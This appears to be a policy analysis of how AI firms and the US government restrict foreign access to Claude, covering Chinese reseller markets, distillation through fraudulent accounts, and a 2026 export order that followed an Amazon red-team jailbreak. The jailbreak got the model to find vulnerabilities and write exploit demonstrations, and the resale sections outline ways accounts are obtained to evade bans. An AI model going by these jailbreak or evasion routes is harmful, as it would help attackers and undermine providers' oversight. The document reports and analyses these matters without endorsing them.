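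Early cases had little effect on other exchanges. In July 2017, the month Binance opened, US authorities shut down BTC-e, a foreign exchange with many American customers, and police arrested one of its operators (U.S. Department of Justice's *BTC-e Operator Pleads Guilty to Money Laundering Conspiracy*). Like Binance, BTC-e had let people trade without identifying themselves. A service provider told Binance's compliance chief about the similarity, but Binance kept its anonymous accounts for another four years.

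In October 2020, the month the CFTC sued BitMEX, a Binance employee asked to exempt the big trading firm with the US passport from document requirements. The compliance chief replied that the "Bitmex incident" had made management more cautious about American connections, but he approved the exemption the same day.

Exchanges made larger changes later. Binance announced identity checks for all users on 20 August 2021, ten days after the BitMEX settlement. KuCoin made them mandatory in August 2023, five months after the CFTC sued Binance, and OKX hired its compliance consultant shortly after Binance pleaded guilty. The timing suggests each case put pressure on the next exchange. But regulators in other countries were also warning the public about Binance in the summer of 2021, so US enforcement may not have been the only cause.

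Binance was also slow to carry out the checks it announced. It said that after 19 October 2021, unverified customers would only be able to withdraw their money. It missed that deadline, and by February 2022 it had verified only about 30% to 40% of its customers. Monthly trading by US trading firms peaked at more than $35 billion in late 2021, two years after the supposed block.

There is little direct evidence of what happened to American trading after the settlements, because the court papers mostly end there. They do show some effects of the earlier negotiations. Once Binance started examining its brokers' controls in 2022, it removed many of the brokers. It finally removed the trading firm from the British Virgin Islands as part of its settlement with FinCEN. Binance made these changes, which an IP block alone had not achieved, when it looked at individual customers and accepted losing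 the revenue.

### Could regulators only reach firms with American ties?

One objection to drawing lessons from these cases is that US authorities could punish only companies with something to lose in the United States. An exchange with no American staff, partners, investors or bank accounts could ignore a court in New York. The companies in the public record would then be the easiest to punish, and their cases would be weak evidence about the rest.

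This is partly true, but large foreign companies tend to have more American ties than their place of registration suggests. Binance's holding companies were in the Cayman Islands and Ireland, but it had more than 100 employees in the United States, including senior executives. An American partner issued its dollar-linked currency, which had more than $23 billion in circulation. OKX sponsored the Tribeca Film Festival in New York. According to the indictment, KuCoin's founders had travelled to California.

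Banks gave regulators another way to put pressure on the exchanges. In 2018, Binance's compliance chief told a colleague that openly doing business with Iran would harm the company's banking relationships. That June, he falsely told a financial institution in a due diligence form that Binance used IP blocking to keep out customers from sanctioned countries. The institution's questions gave Binance a reason to appear compliant, but the institution had no easy way to check the answer. In August 2019, Binance gave similarly misleading information about its block on US customers to a state regulator that supervised one of its partners.

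App stores can be more effective because they control access to customers. In January 2024, Apple and Google removed the apps of Binance, KuCoin and several other foreign exchanges from their Indian stores, after India's financial intelligence unit asked for the exchanges to be blocked. Binance and KuCoin both registered with the unit and paid fines later that year, even though their headquarters and founders were outside India's jurisdiction.

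This kind of pressure works best on companies that want to be large and legitimate. A big AI developer has employees, cloud contracts, bank accounts and apps in many countries, so a regulator could reach it much as regulators reached Binance. A small reseller that takes payment in crypto and changes its name every few months has few of these ties, and the exchange cases give little reason to think fines would stop it.

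## Country lists at AI companies and the resale of access in China

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't offer their AI models in mainland China. Many developers there use them anyway, often through small resellers that charge less than the companies do. Unlike the crypto exchanges' blocks on Americans, the AI companies' country lists are mostly their own policy. No regulator routinely checks how well the lists work, so most of the evidence comes from the companies, the resellers' customers and a few researchers.

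### What the terms of use forbid

Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* allow customers to use Claude only in line with its policy on supported countries and regions. They also make customers responsible for all activity under their accounts. If someone in Shanghai uses an account that a friend opened in Singapore, Anthropic can close the account for breach of contract, but in practice it can do little else to an individual abroad.

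Anthropic opened its public website in July 2023 to users in the United States and the United Kingdom, according to *Claude封号简史*, a history of Claude's account bans (袁, 2026). The company has since added many more countries, but never mainland China.

OpenAI's list is similar. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) names China, Russia and Iran among the places where customers can't use OpenAI's API directly, and notes that OpenAI may suspend accounts that use or resell the API from unsupported countries. Google's Gemini is also officially unavailable in mainland China, according to the education company DeepLearning.AI's article *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*.

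OpenAI used to enforce its list of supported countries loosely. In June 2024, it warned API customers in China and other unsupported places that it would start blocking their traffic on 9 July. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud service, said that its offering to eligible customers in China had not changed, so OpenAI's block closed only one of the two official routes to its models.

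Anthropic is still the strictest of the three. People in China can generally use ChatGPT with a VPN and foreign account details, according to *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions*, a WIRED report from June 2026. Anthropic often closes Claude accounts without warning even when users take the same precautions.

### Anthropic's rule on owners

Anthropic is also the only one of the three known to apply an ownership test. Since September 2025, it has excluded organisations more than 50% owned by companies from unsupported regions. 新智元's *Anthropic拟全面封禁地下通道* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology press, quotes Anthropic as claiming in July 2026 that no other frontier developer expressly had such a rule. If so, the engineer in Paris who works for a Chinese group's French subsidiary could use OpenAI's or Google's models at work, but not Claude.

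Anthropic bars any organisation whose ownership puts it under the control of an unsupported region, and gives majority ownership as one case. Suppose a Chinese group and a French group each own half of a joint venture. A 50% stake would meet the threshold in US sanctions rules but not Anthropic's, which requires more than 50%. Anthropic could still refuse the joint venture if the Chinese group controlled it. This makes the rule harder to avoid by selling a few shares, but some companies can't tell in advance whether they qualify for access.

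Anthropic gave mainly national security reasons for the rule, such as the risk of military use. It also raised a commercial concern, that these companies could use distillation to compete with technology companies in the United States and allied countries.

An executive told the Financial Times that the rule could also reduce Anthropic's revenue by the "low hundreds of millions of dollars" and that competitors might win some of the lost customers, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Bars Companies Majority-Owned by Chinese Entities from Buying its AI Services*.

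### Scientists who used ChatGPT where it was unavailable

People got around country lists from the beginning. In *Where there's a will there's a way* (2024), Honglin Bao, Mengyi Sun and Misha Teplitskiy measured how often scientists used ChatGPT in countries where OpenAI didn't offer it. Early versions of ChatGPT overused words such as "delve", so the researchers trained a classifier on abstracts of scientific papers before and after ChatGPT had polished them, then ran it on papers posted online before peer review.

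By August 2023, about 12.6% of these papers showed signs of ChatGPT use, which was 7.7% higher in countries without legal access. This pattern appeared before a major Chinese alternative was widely available.

This is good evidence that the block didn't stop scientists from using ChatGPT, but it doesn't show that the block had no effect. Researchers who write in English as a second language have more reason to want help, so use in China might have been higher without the block. Polishing an abstract also takes only a few minutes of access, which a colleague abroad could provide.

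### Who sells access, and at what price

Programmers who use AI all day need more reliable access. Chinese resellers called transfer stations provide it by taking payment in yuan and passing customers' requests to Anthropic through accounts held abroad. Anthropic sees the reseller's account and location, much as it sees Zed's address when a request comes through that editor.

Qian's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* describes a long supply chain behind these resellers. Some suppliers register accounts in bulk, others provide phone numbers or payment services, and others recruit people in poorer countries to pass identity checks. The customers include students, professors, individual programmers, companies and smaller resellers. Because few sellers run the whole chain, most can keep operating when Anthropic closes one reseller's accounts.

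The market seems large, but there are no reliable figures for its size. IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026) relays press reports that six of the 30 companies in one Beijing office building resold AI access, and that China had tens of thousands of such businesses. The building is in Haidian, a centre of universities and technology companies, so it is probably not typical. Qian points out that Singapore had the highest Claude use per person in the world in April 2026. Some of that use may be Chinese traffic passing through Singapore, but a rich city with many software companies would probably rank high anyway.

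AI companies bill by the token, a short piece of text. Resellers usually charge one yuan for tokens that Anthropic sells for one dollar, or around 14% of the official price at about seven yuan to the dollar. Some charge as little as 10%.

Resellers can charge so little partly because they pay less themselves. They use promotional credits, discounts and other people's unused quotas, or divide one flat-rate subscription among several customers. Some of their accounts were bought with stolen credit cards. They may also give customers a cheaper model than the one advertised, or charge for more tokens than the work should need.

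The advertised price can therefore mislead. Suppose a job would cost $100 at Anthropic's prices and a reseller charges $14. If the reseller's system uses twice as many tokens, the customer pays $28. If the reseller secretly uses a model with a list price one-tenth as high, the customer pays $14 for a job that would have cost $10 at that model's list price.

The reseller also gets all of its customers' prompts and the model's answers, which can include a company's source code. According to Qian, several Chinese developers claim that resellers make their real profit by selling these records. Qian couldn't verify how common this is, and DeepLearning.AI cautions that Qian's account relies largely on interviews and circumstantial evidence.

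China's government seems to tolerate the trade. Companies there must register AI services and have them assessed for security, which most resellers don't do. Qian reports that small operators usually escape punishment but that the risk increases as they grow. This gives resellers a reason to stay small, which makes them harder for Anthropic to find.

### Do customers get the model they pay for?

Zhang and colleagues tested whether resellers supply the models they advertise. They studied what they call shadow APIs, services that sell indirect access in restricted regions through their own accounts and don't disclose how they obtain it.

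The researchers began with 2,113 papers with available code from two AI conferences in 2024. Of these, 92 used a language model's API, and 21 of the 92 used at least one shadow API. The researchers then searched public code for the shadow APIs' web addresses, which led them to more papers and services. In total, they found 17 services used in 187 papers, 116 of which had been accepted by peer-reviewed conferences or journals.

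Most of the services offered customers little protection. Individuals who didn't clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the 17, and only one service had a valid company registration in China. Four had closed by the time the researchers finished writing.

The researchers tested eight models on each of three popular services, for 24 tests in all. They used a fingerprinting program to send each model a fixed set of questions and compare the answers with those of known models. **In 11 of the 24 tests, the answers best matched a model other than the one advertised.** In three more, the program identified the advertised model, but the answers were unusually different from the official version's.

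Some customers appeared to be getting a much weaker model than the one advertised. Two services advertised GPT-5, but their answers most resembled those of GLM-4-9B, a small open model from China. Two of the three services also appeared to be selling the version of DeepSeek's model without reasoning as the reasoning model.

But four of the 11 mismatches pointed to a larger or newer model than the one advertised, such as GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-mini. A dishonest seller would have little reason to make that substitution, so some mismatches may be mistakes by the service or the fingerprinting program. When the researchers tested the program on models they ran themselves, it wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases. At that rate, it would produce about one false alarm in 24 tests. The trial didn't include every pair of similar models, so the real error rate could be higher.

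The right model could also perform badly. The fingerprinting program identified the model on all three services as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, but on a set of medical exam questions the model scored only about 37% through the services, compared with 83.8% through the official API. The researchers couldn't determine the cause, which might have been how the services set up the model.

The services also differed in quality. On maths and science tests, one came within three percentage points of the official accuracy on average, while another fell almost ten points short. These results cover only three of the 17 services that Qian says the study audited. The researchers picked the three partly for their popularity, so the other 14 could be better or worse.

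### Distillation through false accounts

Resellers also supply companies that want to train their own models on Claude's answers. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the number of exchanges, each consisting of a request and its answer:

| Laboratory | Exchanges | What it wanted from Claude | Some of Anthropic's evidence |
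|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, rewording of politically sensitive questions | Request data that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, coding, use of software tools, computer vision | Request data that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and use of software tools | Request data, and timing that matched its product plans |

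DeepSeek is the best known of the three, but it accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges. MiniMax accounted for nearly 80%. Anthropic discovered MiniMax's campaign while it was still under way. MiniMax redirected almost half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

Each account averaged only about 700 exchanges, which a busy programmer could easily reach. Anthropic therefore had to look for connections between accounts, such as shared payment methods, coordinated timing and thousands of near-identical requests. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers.

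Closing accounts quickly limits distillation much less when the laboratory uses thousands of accounts and its supplier replaces each one Anthropic closes. To slow such a campaign, Anthropic has to find and close most of the accounts at about the same time.

On 23 April 2026, the White House issued a memo about "industrial-scale" distillation by Chinese companies. Qian argues that the memo and Anthropic's announcement both treat resellers as a tool laboratories designed for distillation, although laboratories are only a few of the customers in a much larger market. The criticism is fairer to the memo than to Anthropic, which described the resellers as commercial services with other customers. In June, Anthropic made a similar accusation against companies affiliated with Alibaba, according to The News International's *Anthropic closes loopholes allowing Chinese access to Claude AI* (2026).

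Anthropic explained how it had identified the three laboratories, but it didn't publish records that outsiders could check, and its announcement includes no reply from them. Some critics called Anthropic hypocritical because AI companies train their own models on copyrighted work. Others suspected that it wanted tighter regulation of its Chinese competitors. These criticisms concern Anthropic's fairness and motives, so they aren't reasons to doubt that the exchanges took place.

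Anthropic also claimed that these laboratories' rapid progress depended "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. Its figures are weaker evidence for this claim because they measure how many answers the laboratories collected, not how much those answers improved the laboratories' models.

### Eleven million closed accounts

Anthropic responded by looking for groups of related accounts and sharing what it found with cloud companies and other AI developers. It also tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, the categories people had most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. In April 2026, it introduced identity checks for some users.

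*Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions* (Chang, 2026) relays reports that two large companies, Ant Group and ByteDance, had used Claude through foreign companies and cloud services. In July, Anthropic stepped up its efforts to detect such access, and it expanded its monitoring again in August and September.

Anthropic banned 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025), 1.45 million in the second half, and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026. These figures include bans for every kind of violation, such as fraud and dangerous requests. They are also counts of accounts rather than people, so one reseller could be responsible for thousands of bans.

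When Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it disclosed that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of the year came from customers whose access it later limited or ended because they broke its rules. 袁 estimates this revenue at $1.65 billion to $2.31 billion. The disclosure didn't separate regional violations from other kinds, so the amount from China could be much smaller.

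The income creates a conflict of interest like that of the crypto exchanges, which earned fees from the Americans they claimed to exclude. Anthropic at least disclosed the revenue and warned investors that stricter enforcement could slow its growth, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026). Some resellers cost Anthropic money, because they use free credits or get far more usage from a flat-rate subscription than its price covers.

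### What the closures cost permitted users

Anthropic banned some people who had followed the rules. In the first half of 2026, it reversed 42,000 of the 398,000 bans that users appealed, or about 11%. In the previous six months, it reversed 1,700 of 52,000, or about 3%, according to *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately*. The higher rate suggests that Anthropic made more mistakes as it closed more accounts, although it may also have become more willing to reverse a ban.

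The reversals were 0.4% of all bans, but the true error rate is probably higher, because some honest users don't appeal. It is unlikely to be as high as 11%, since a reseller with thousands of false accounts has little reason to appeal each ban.

A ban can harm users even if Anthropic later reverses it. Some companies have reported losing access to Claude for the whole organisation at once. A programmer who depends on Claude may have to stop work during the appeal.

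Anthropic's latest policy, which took effect on 12 November 2026, bases access on location and company ownership, so a Chinese passport shouldn't disqualify anyone living in a permitted country. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) describes users who passed an identity check with a Chinese passport and later lost their accounts, while others kept theirs. These reports don't establish where the users lived, so Anthropic may have had other evidence against the ones it banned.

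Anthropic also lost some users' trust by hiding one of its checks. According to 新智元, a security researcher found that Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, had been looking for signs that a user was in a restricted region and marking the user's requests. An Anthropic employee confirmed this, described it as an experiment and said the company would remove it.

Anthropic has added a Chinese-language interface and a payment option for UnionPay, China's main card network. Under ESMA's guidelines for crypto firms, such features could be evidence that a company is soliciting customers in China. But Anthropic also has Chinese-speaking customers in places such as Singapore and Taiwan, which is a reasonable explanation for at least the interface.

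### Have the limits failed?

Qian argues that blocking access rarely stops determined users and mainly creates a profitable market for people who can get round the block. Much of the evidence supports this. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, people in China soon posted their impressions of it on social media. Low resale prices also suggest that the block has not made Claude too expensive for them.

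Customers in China who buy through resellers get a worse service. They may receive the wrong model, expose their code to a stranger or lose access when the reseller disappears. These problems make resold access less attractive even when the price is low, and they probably deter companies more than students. 新智元 reports that large Chinese technology companies rarely use resellers because they fear leaking confidential information. They prefer to buy through their foreign subsidiaries, which Anthropic can identify and refuse.

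**The limits therefore seem to work best against large companies that want a lawful contract and worst against individuals.** Similarly, financial regulators had more power over big exchanges than over small, anonymous firms. For Anthropic's purposes, the limits partly succeed, because the ownership rule makes it harder for a large Chinese company to build its business on Claude, even if some of its engineers use Claude privately.

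The limits are much less reliable against people who need only a little access to do serious harm. Anthropic determined that in September 2025 a hacking group backed by the Chinese state had used Claude Code in attacks on about 30 organisations, and that a few of the attacks succeeded. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) summarises this account from Anthropic's share filing, in which the company also acknowledges that third parties have circumvented its controls. A group like this doesn't need cheap access or millions of answers, and it can replace an account that Anthropic closes.

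Resale can make dangerous users harder to find. If Anthropic sold directly to customers in China, it could check their identities and watch each account for suspicious patterns. A reseller combines many customers' requests and spreads them over many accounts, so Anthropic may not know which requests came from the same person. But direct sales would give China's military and intelligence services easier access through ordinary companies, which is what Anthropic most wants to prevent.

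In the longer term, blocking access can also help Chinese competitors. The absence of ChatGPT and other OpenAI products in China helped local developers such as Alibaba and Baidu to grow, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025). WIRED found in 2026 that Chinese programmers still preferred Claude for writing code. As long as they do, resellers will have customers. If Chinese models catch up, demand for resold access will fall, but the block will also deny Chinese users very little.

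Resale prices could help show whether Anthropic's recent enforcement has worked. Qian's figures, 10% to 14% of the official price, date from May 2026, before the tighter controls of July to September. If accounts have become harder to get and keep, resellers should now be charging more or providing the advertised model less often.

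## The US order of June 2026 barring foreign nationals from two Claude models

Anthropic wrote its own rules on China, so it could decide how strictly and quickly to enforce them. In June 2026, however, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using two of its models and gave it about 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign, so it shut off both models for everyone. The government withdrew the order 18 days later.

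### The first three days

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was on general sale, while Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, went only to a small group of cybersecurity partners.

A week earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order setting up a voluntary scheme for developers to let the government examine their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. According to the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, Trump had dropped an earlier plan for a 90-day review after industry leaders argued it would slow American AI development.

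Before the launch, Anthropic, the US and British governments and several private testers spent thousands of hours trying to get past Fable 5's safeguards. None found a jailbreak that worked for a wide range of dangerous requests.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a narrower one. Their prompts got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw.

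In Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), an administration official said the jailbreak had alarmed the administration, which had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. The official wanted the models locked down until the government's national security agencies had strengthened their own defences, which might take a few weeks.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for noncompliance, according to a Bloomberg story reprinted by News Times as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order also applied to foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Two law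 firms, HSF Kramer and Spencer Fane, said Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply.

Anthropic disabled both models for all customers that night. Its older models kept working.

### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

Lutnick's letter gave no details of the danger, and Anthropic argued that there was little. It tested weaker models, and several, including Kimi K2.7, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, found the same flaws. Every model it tried, even the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the exploit demonstration. Kimi is made by Moonshot, a Chinese laboratory that Anthropic had accused of distillation, so hackers in China could have got the same help from a domestic model.

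David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, gave a very different account. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026), Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". In Sacks's account, the government asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused.

Anthropic had an interest in playing down the jailbreak, but it had outside support. According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. The R Street Institute quotes a researcher who reviewed the findings and thought the Amazon team had asked only what "normal defenders would ask AI". The government didn't publish any technical evidence. Anthropic's account is therefore more convincing on the public record, although officials may have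 had information they couldn't release.

The US government may also have been worried about Chinese access to Mythos. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, mentions a single-source report that a China-linked group had gained access to the model. Anthropic replied that the government had never raised this with it. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) describes US concern that some Mythos partners, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company, were too closely linked to China.

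A concern about China would help explain why Lutnick chose to bar foreign nationals. A nationality rule is a poor remedy for a jailbreak alone, because American criminals can use a jailbreak as easily as foreign criminals can. It makes more sense against a foreign intelligence service that wants to use the model or copy its abilities.

Hoefer distinguishes two grounds for controlling a model. Under an incremental-risk approach, the government considers how much the model adds to what an adversary can already get elsewhere. Under a capability-based approach, a dangerous capability is enough to justify control, even if other models have it too. Anthropic's defence relied on the first approach. The second is easier to administer because officials don't need to know what every other model can do. It also lets them act before a capability spreads, after which they can't take it back.

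This last argument is weaker for a hosted model than for open weights, because the provider can still withdraw a hosted model. If Commerce had applied the capability-based approach consistently, it would also have had to control GPT-5.5, which it did not. On the public facts, the order fits neither approach well.

### An exemption for trusted partners

On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US institutions, including large companies and government agencies. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to serve the listed organisations "and their foreign national employees", or to let its own foreign employees use the model. Lutnick had considered "diversion risks", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Diversion is when a controlled product reaches someone other than the approved customer.

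An Indian engineer at an approved American power company could therefore use Mythos 5 again. The exemption replaced a test of each person's nationality with a list of approved organisations, which was much easier for Anthropic to apply. Financial regulators do something similar when they let foreign firms serve professional clients but not the general public. But the exemption didn't help Fable 5's users. There were far more of them, and most didn't belong to organisations that the government could review one by one.

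### The terms of the settlement

Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. According to Spencer Fane, Anthropic had committed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic didn't keep its commitments.

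In its announcement, Anthropic promised the government early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, so that officials could test the models and their safeguards. It also promised to share information about serious jailbreaks quickly and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. After the order was withdrawn, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on which other partners could have Mythos 5.

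Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers, to block the technique in Amazon's report. The classifier blocked it in more than 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Anthropic said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

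Fable 5 thus came back with a stricter filter on everyone's requests instead of a limit on who could use it. A filter like this doesn't depend on knowing users' location or nationality, so a VPN or a reseller's account doesn't help someone bypass it. But it also makes the model slightly less useful for permitted users in every country.

Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is. The scale would measure how far the jailbreak goes beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. The first criterion is essentially Hoefer's incremental-risk test. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score very low on that criterion because much weaker models could do the same things.

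Spencer Fane, which represented a customer that sued over the order, criticises the settlement because Lutnick set no criteria for reimposing the controls and gave Anthropic no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. The firm isn't neutral, but these gaps matter for anyone who relies on the model. Customers had no say in the negotiations and could lose access again without warning.

### How one letter created a licence requirement

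Lutnick used an is-informed letter, a notice to one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, can use these letters to impose licence requirements immediately, without consulting the public. It had sent such letters to the chip company Nvidia about sales to China.

According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick relied on two provisions. The first, section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, as published by the Bureau of Industry and Security, lets the bureau require a licence when there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will go to military intelligence in China, Russia, Venezuela or one of several other countries.

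The order went much further than this list of countries, applying to a Canadian accountant as well as a Russian intelligence officer. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' hacking abilities could justify concern about foreign military intelligence, but finds no precedent for using this provision against every foreign person.

The government could reply that the provision also covers diversion. If anyone in Canada can open an account, so can a Russian officer who appears to be in Canada, and a ban limited to Russia would be easy to evade. This is a reasonable argument for a wide rule, but it doesn't justify cutting off a carefully checked Canadian company. Anthropic could have applied for a licence for such a company, but BIS reviews applications under this section with a presumption of denial.

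The second provision, section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security, including controls imposed "by informing a person that a license is required". But it applies to technologies that the government has identified through a process with a notice and comment period, according to the statute's text on govinfo.

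On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked Lutnick whether Commerce had followed this process. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, contained twelve questions, including what evidence Commerce had, whether other models had the same capability, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted.

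### Does answering a prompt export anything?

Even a valid is-informed letter requires a licence only for an export, a re-export or a transfer within a foreign country. If a user in Toronto asks Fable 5 a question, the model stays on Anthropic's servers and the user receives only text, so it's unclear what, if anything, Anthropic has exported.

For users inside the United States, the government has to rely on the deemed export rule. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016), releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. For example, an American company that shows a controlled chip design to a French engineer in California is treated as exporting the design to France.

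The dispute is therefore about what counts as a "release". Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *15 C.F.R. § 734.15* (2016), a company releases technology when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals the technology, or receives it in a spoken or written exchange. Rozenshtein considers three things that Commerce might have meant to control:

| Possible export | Who a control would affect | Main difficulty |
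|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Foreign employees who can handle them | Ordinary users never receive the weights |
| Access to the running model | Every foreign user | BIS had treated cloud access as outside export control |
| Particular answers | Foreign users who receive controlled technical information | Most answers contain none |

The weights fit the law best because they are the technology itself, and anyone who had them and enough computing power could run a copy of the model. But a control on weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign researchers, some of whom might be needed to fix the jailbreak.

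### Three opinions on cloud computing

Access to the running model is harder to control under the existing export rules, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had repeatedly interpreted them as not covering online computing services. In 2009, a company asked about renting out computing power over the internet, and BIS replied that the service wasn't subject to the rules because the provider didn't send the customer any goods, software or technology (BIS, 2009). The provider therefore didn't have to ask about customers' nationality, whereas Anthropic would have had to in June 2026.

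In a second opinion, in 2011, BIS decided that cloud companies didn't need deemed export licences for the foreign IT staff who maintained their systems, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2013), another law firm. The third, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), dealt with software that customers use online without downloading it. BIS again found no export of software, even when the user was a foreign government. The lawyer Thomas DeButts (2014) concluded that companies could now provide cloud services to customers abroad without an export authorisation.

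These opinions are a serious problem for the government. Companies relied on them for years, and according to Mayer Brown, they were still on the BIS website in June 2026. The House had also passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many of its members thought BIS lacked the power to do so.

But the opinions don't settle the matter for AI. In the 2009 case, customers ran their own programs and the provider couldn't see what they were doing. In the 2014 case, users sent in their own data and got it back processed. An AI model, however, can give users technical information they never had. BIS allowed for this possibility in 2014, when it acknowledged that there "may be export of technology" even without an export of software. It had also warned in 2009 that a provider would need a licence if it knew that its service would directly help with certain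 missile, chemical or biological weapons work.

The opinions are therefore strong evidence against treating access itself as an export, but much weaker evidence about whether an answer that explains how to build a weapon is one.

### Object code, distillation and dangerous answers

The same regulations treat source code, which programmers write and read, differently from object code, which a computer runs. A company makes a deemed export if it releases source code to a foreign person in the United States, but not if it releases object code.

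Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares object code with access to Fable 5. An engineer can sometimes work backwards from object code to source code, slowly and imperfectly, but the law doesn't count object code as a deemed export. A user who sends prompts to Fable 5 gets even less, because they receive no part of the program.

The government's best response is probably that access to Fable 5 in effect transfers the technology if a laboratory can copy the model's abilities from its answers, a process called distillation. The Harvard essay replies that laborious extraction is just as possible with object code, and cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that potential access to technology isn't a release.

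Anthropic's accusations against the three Chinese laboratories suggest that distillation was more than a theoretical possibility by 2026. This makes the comparison with object code less convincing for a laboratory that queries the model systematically. It does little to weaken the comparison for an accountant who asks a few questions about a spreadsheet, but the order barred both kinds of user.

Another theory avoids the problem of access by treating each answer as a possible export. The regulations define technology broadly to include information needed to develop or use a controlled item. If Fable 5's answer to a foreign user contained instructions for building a controlled hacking tool, Anthropic would clearly have released that information. Rozenshtein considers this argument plausible.

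This theory usefully focuses on the answers that could do harm. But Lutnick placed the licence requirement on the two models and didn't identify any controlled items that their answers might help someone build. To justify a ban on all access, the government would also have to show that Anthropic's safeguards couldn't reliably stop the dangerous answers, the factual point the two sides disputed.

The legal justification for the order was therefore weakest for ordinary users, whom the order affected most. It was stronger for employees who could handle the model weights and for a small number of dangerous answers.

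The government had few better options under existing law. A Biden-era regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule, would have added some model weights to the list of controlled items, but the government never enforced it. The Trump administration announced its repeal in 2025, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed the repeal in November 2026 with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Sanctions law can restrict cloud services, as it already does for Russia, but it comes from a different statute and exempts "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publish technical thresholds in a temporary category of its control list, so all developers would know which models it was concerned about.

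### The lawsuit that ended without a ruling

On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued the US government over the loss of Fable 5. It asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, partly on the grounds that Commerce had exceeded its powers.

Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. So no court decided whether remote access to a model is an export. Anthropic, which had the most at stake, negotiated instead of suing. HSF Kramer thinks other companies may also find negotiation quicker than litigation. If they do, the government can keep using a doubtful power without defending it.

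### Why nationality was harder to check than location

Anthropic could probably have blocked most foreign connections within 90 minutes, because it already looked up IP addresses to enforce its country list. But this wouldn't have satisfied the order, which also applied to foreigners in the United States.

The order would have barred a German student in Boston on a visa but not a Chinese citizen there with a green card, because US export rules don't treat lawful permanent residents as foreign persons. A rule based on location would have admitted both. To apply the order, Anthropic would have needed to know each user's immigration status as well as their nationality.

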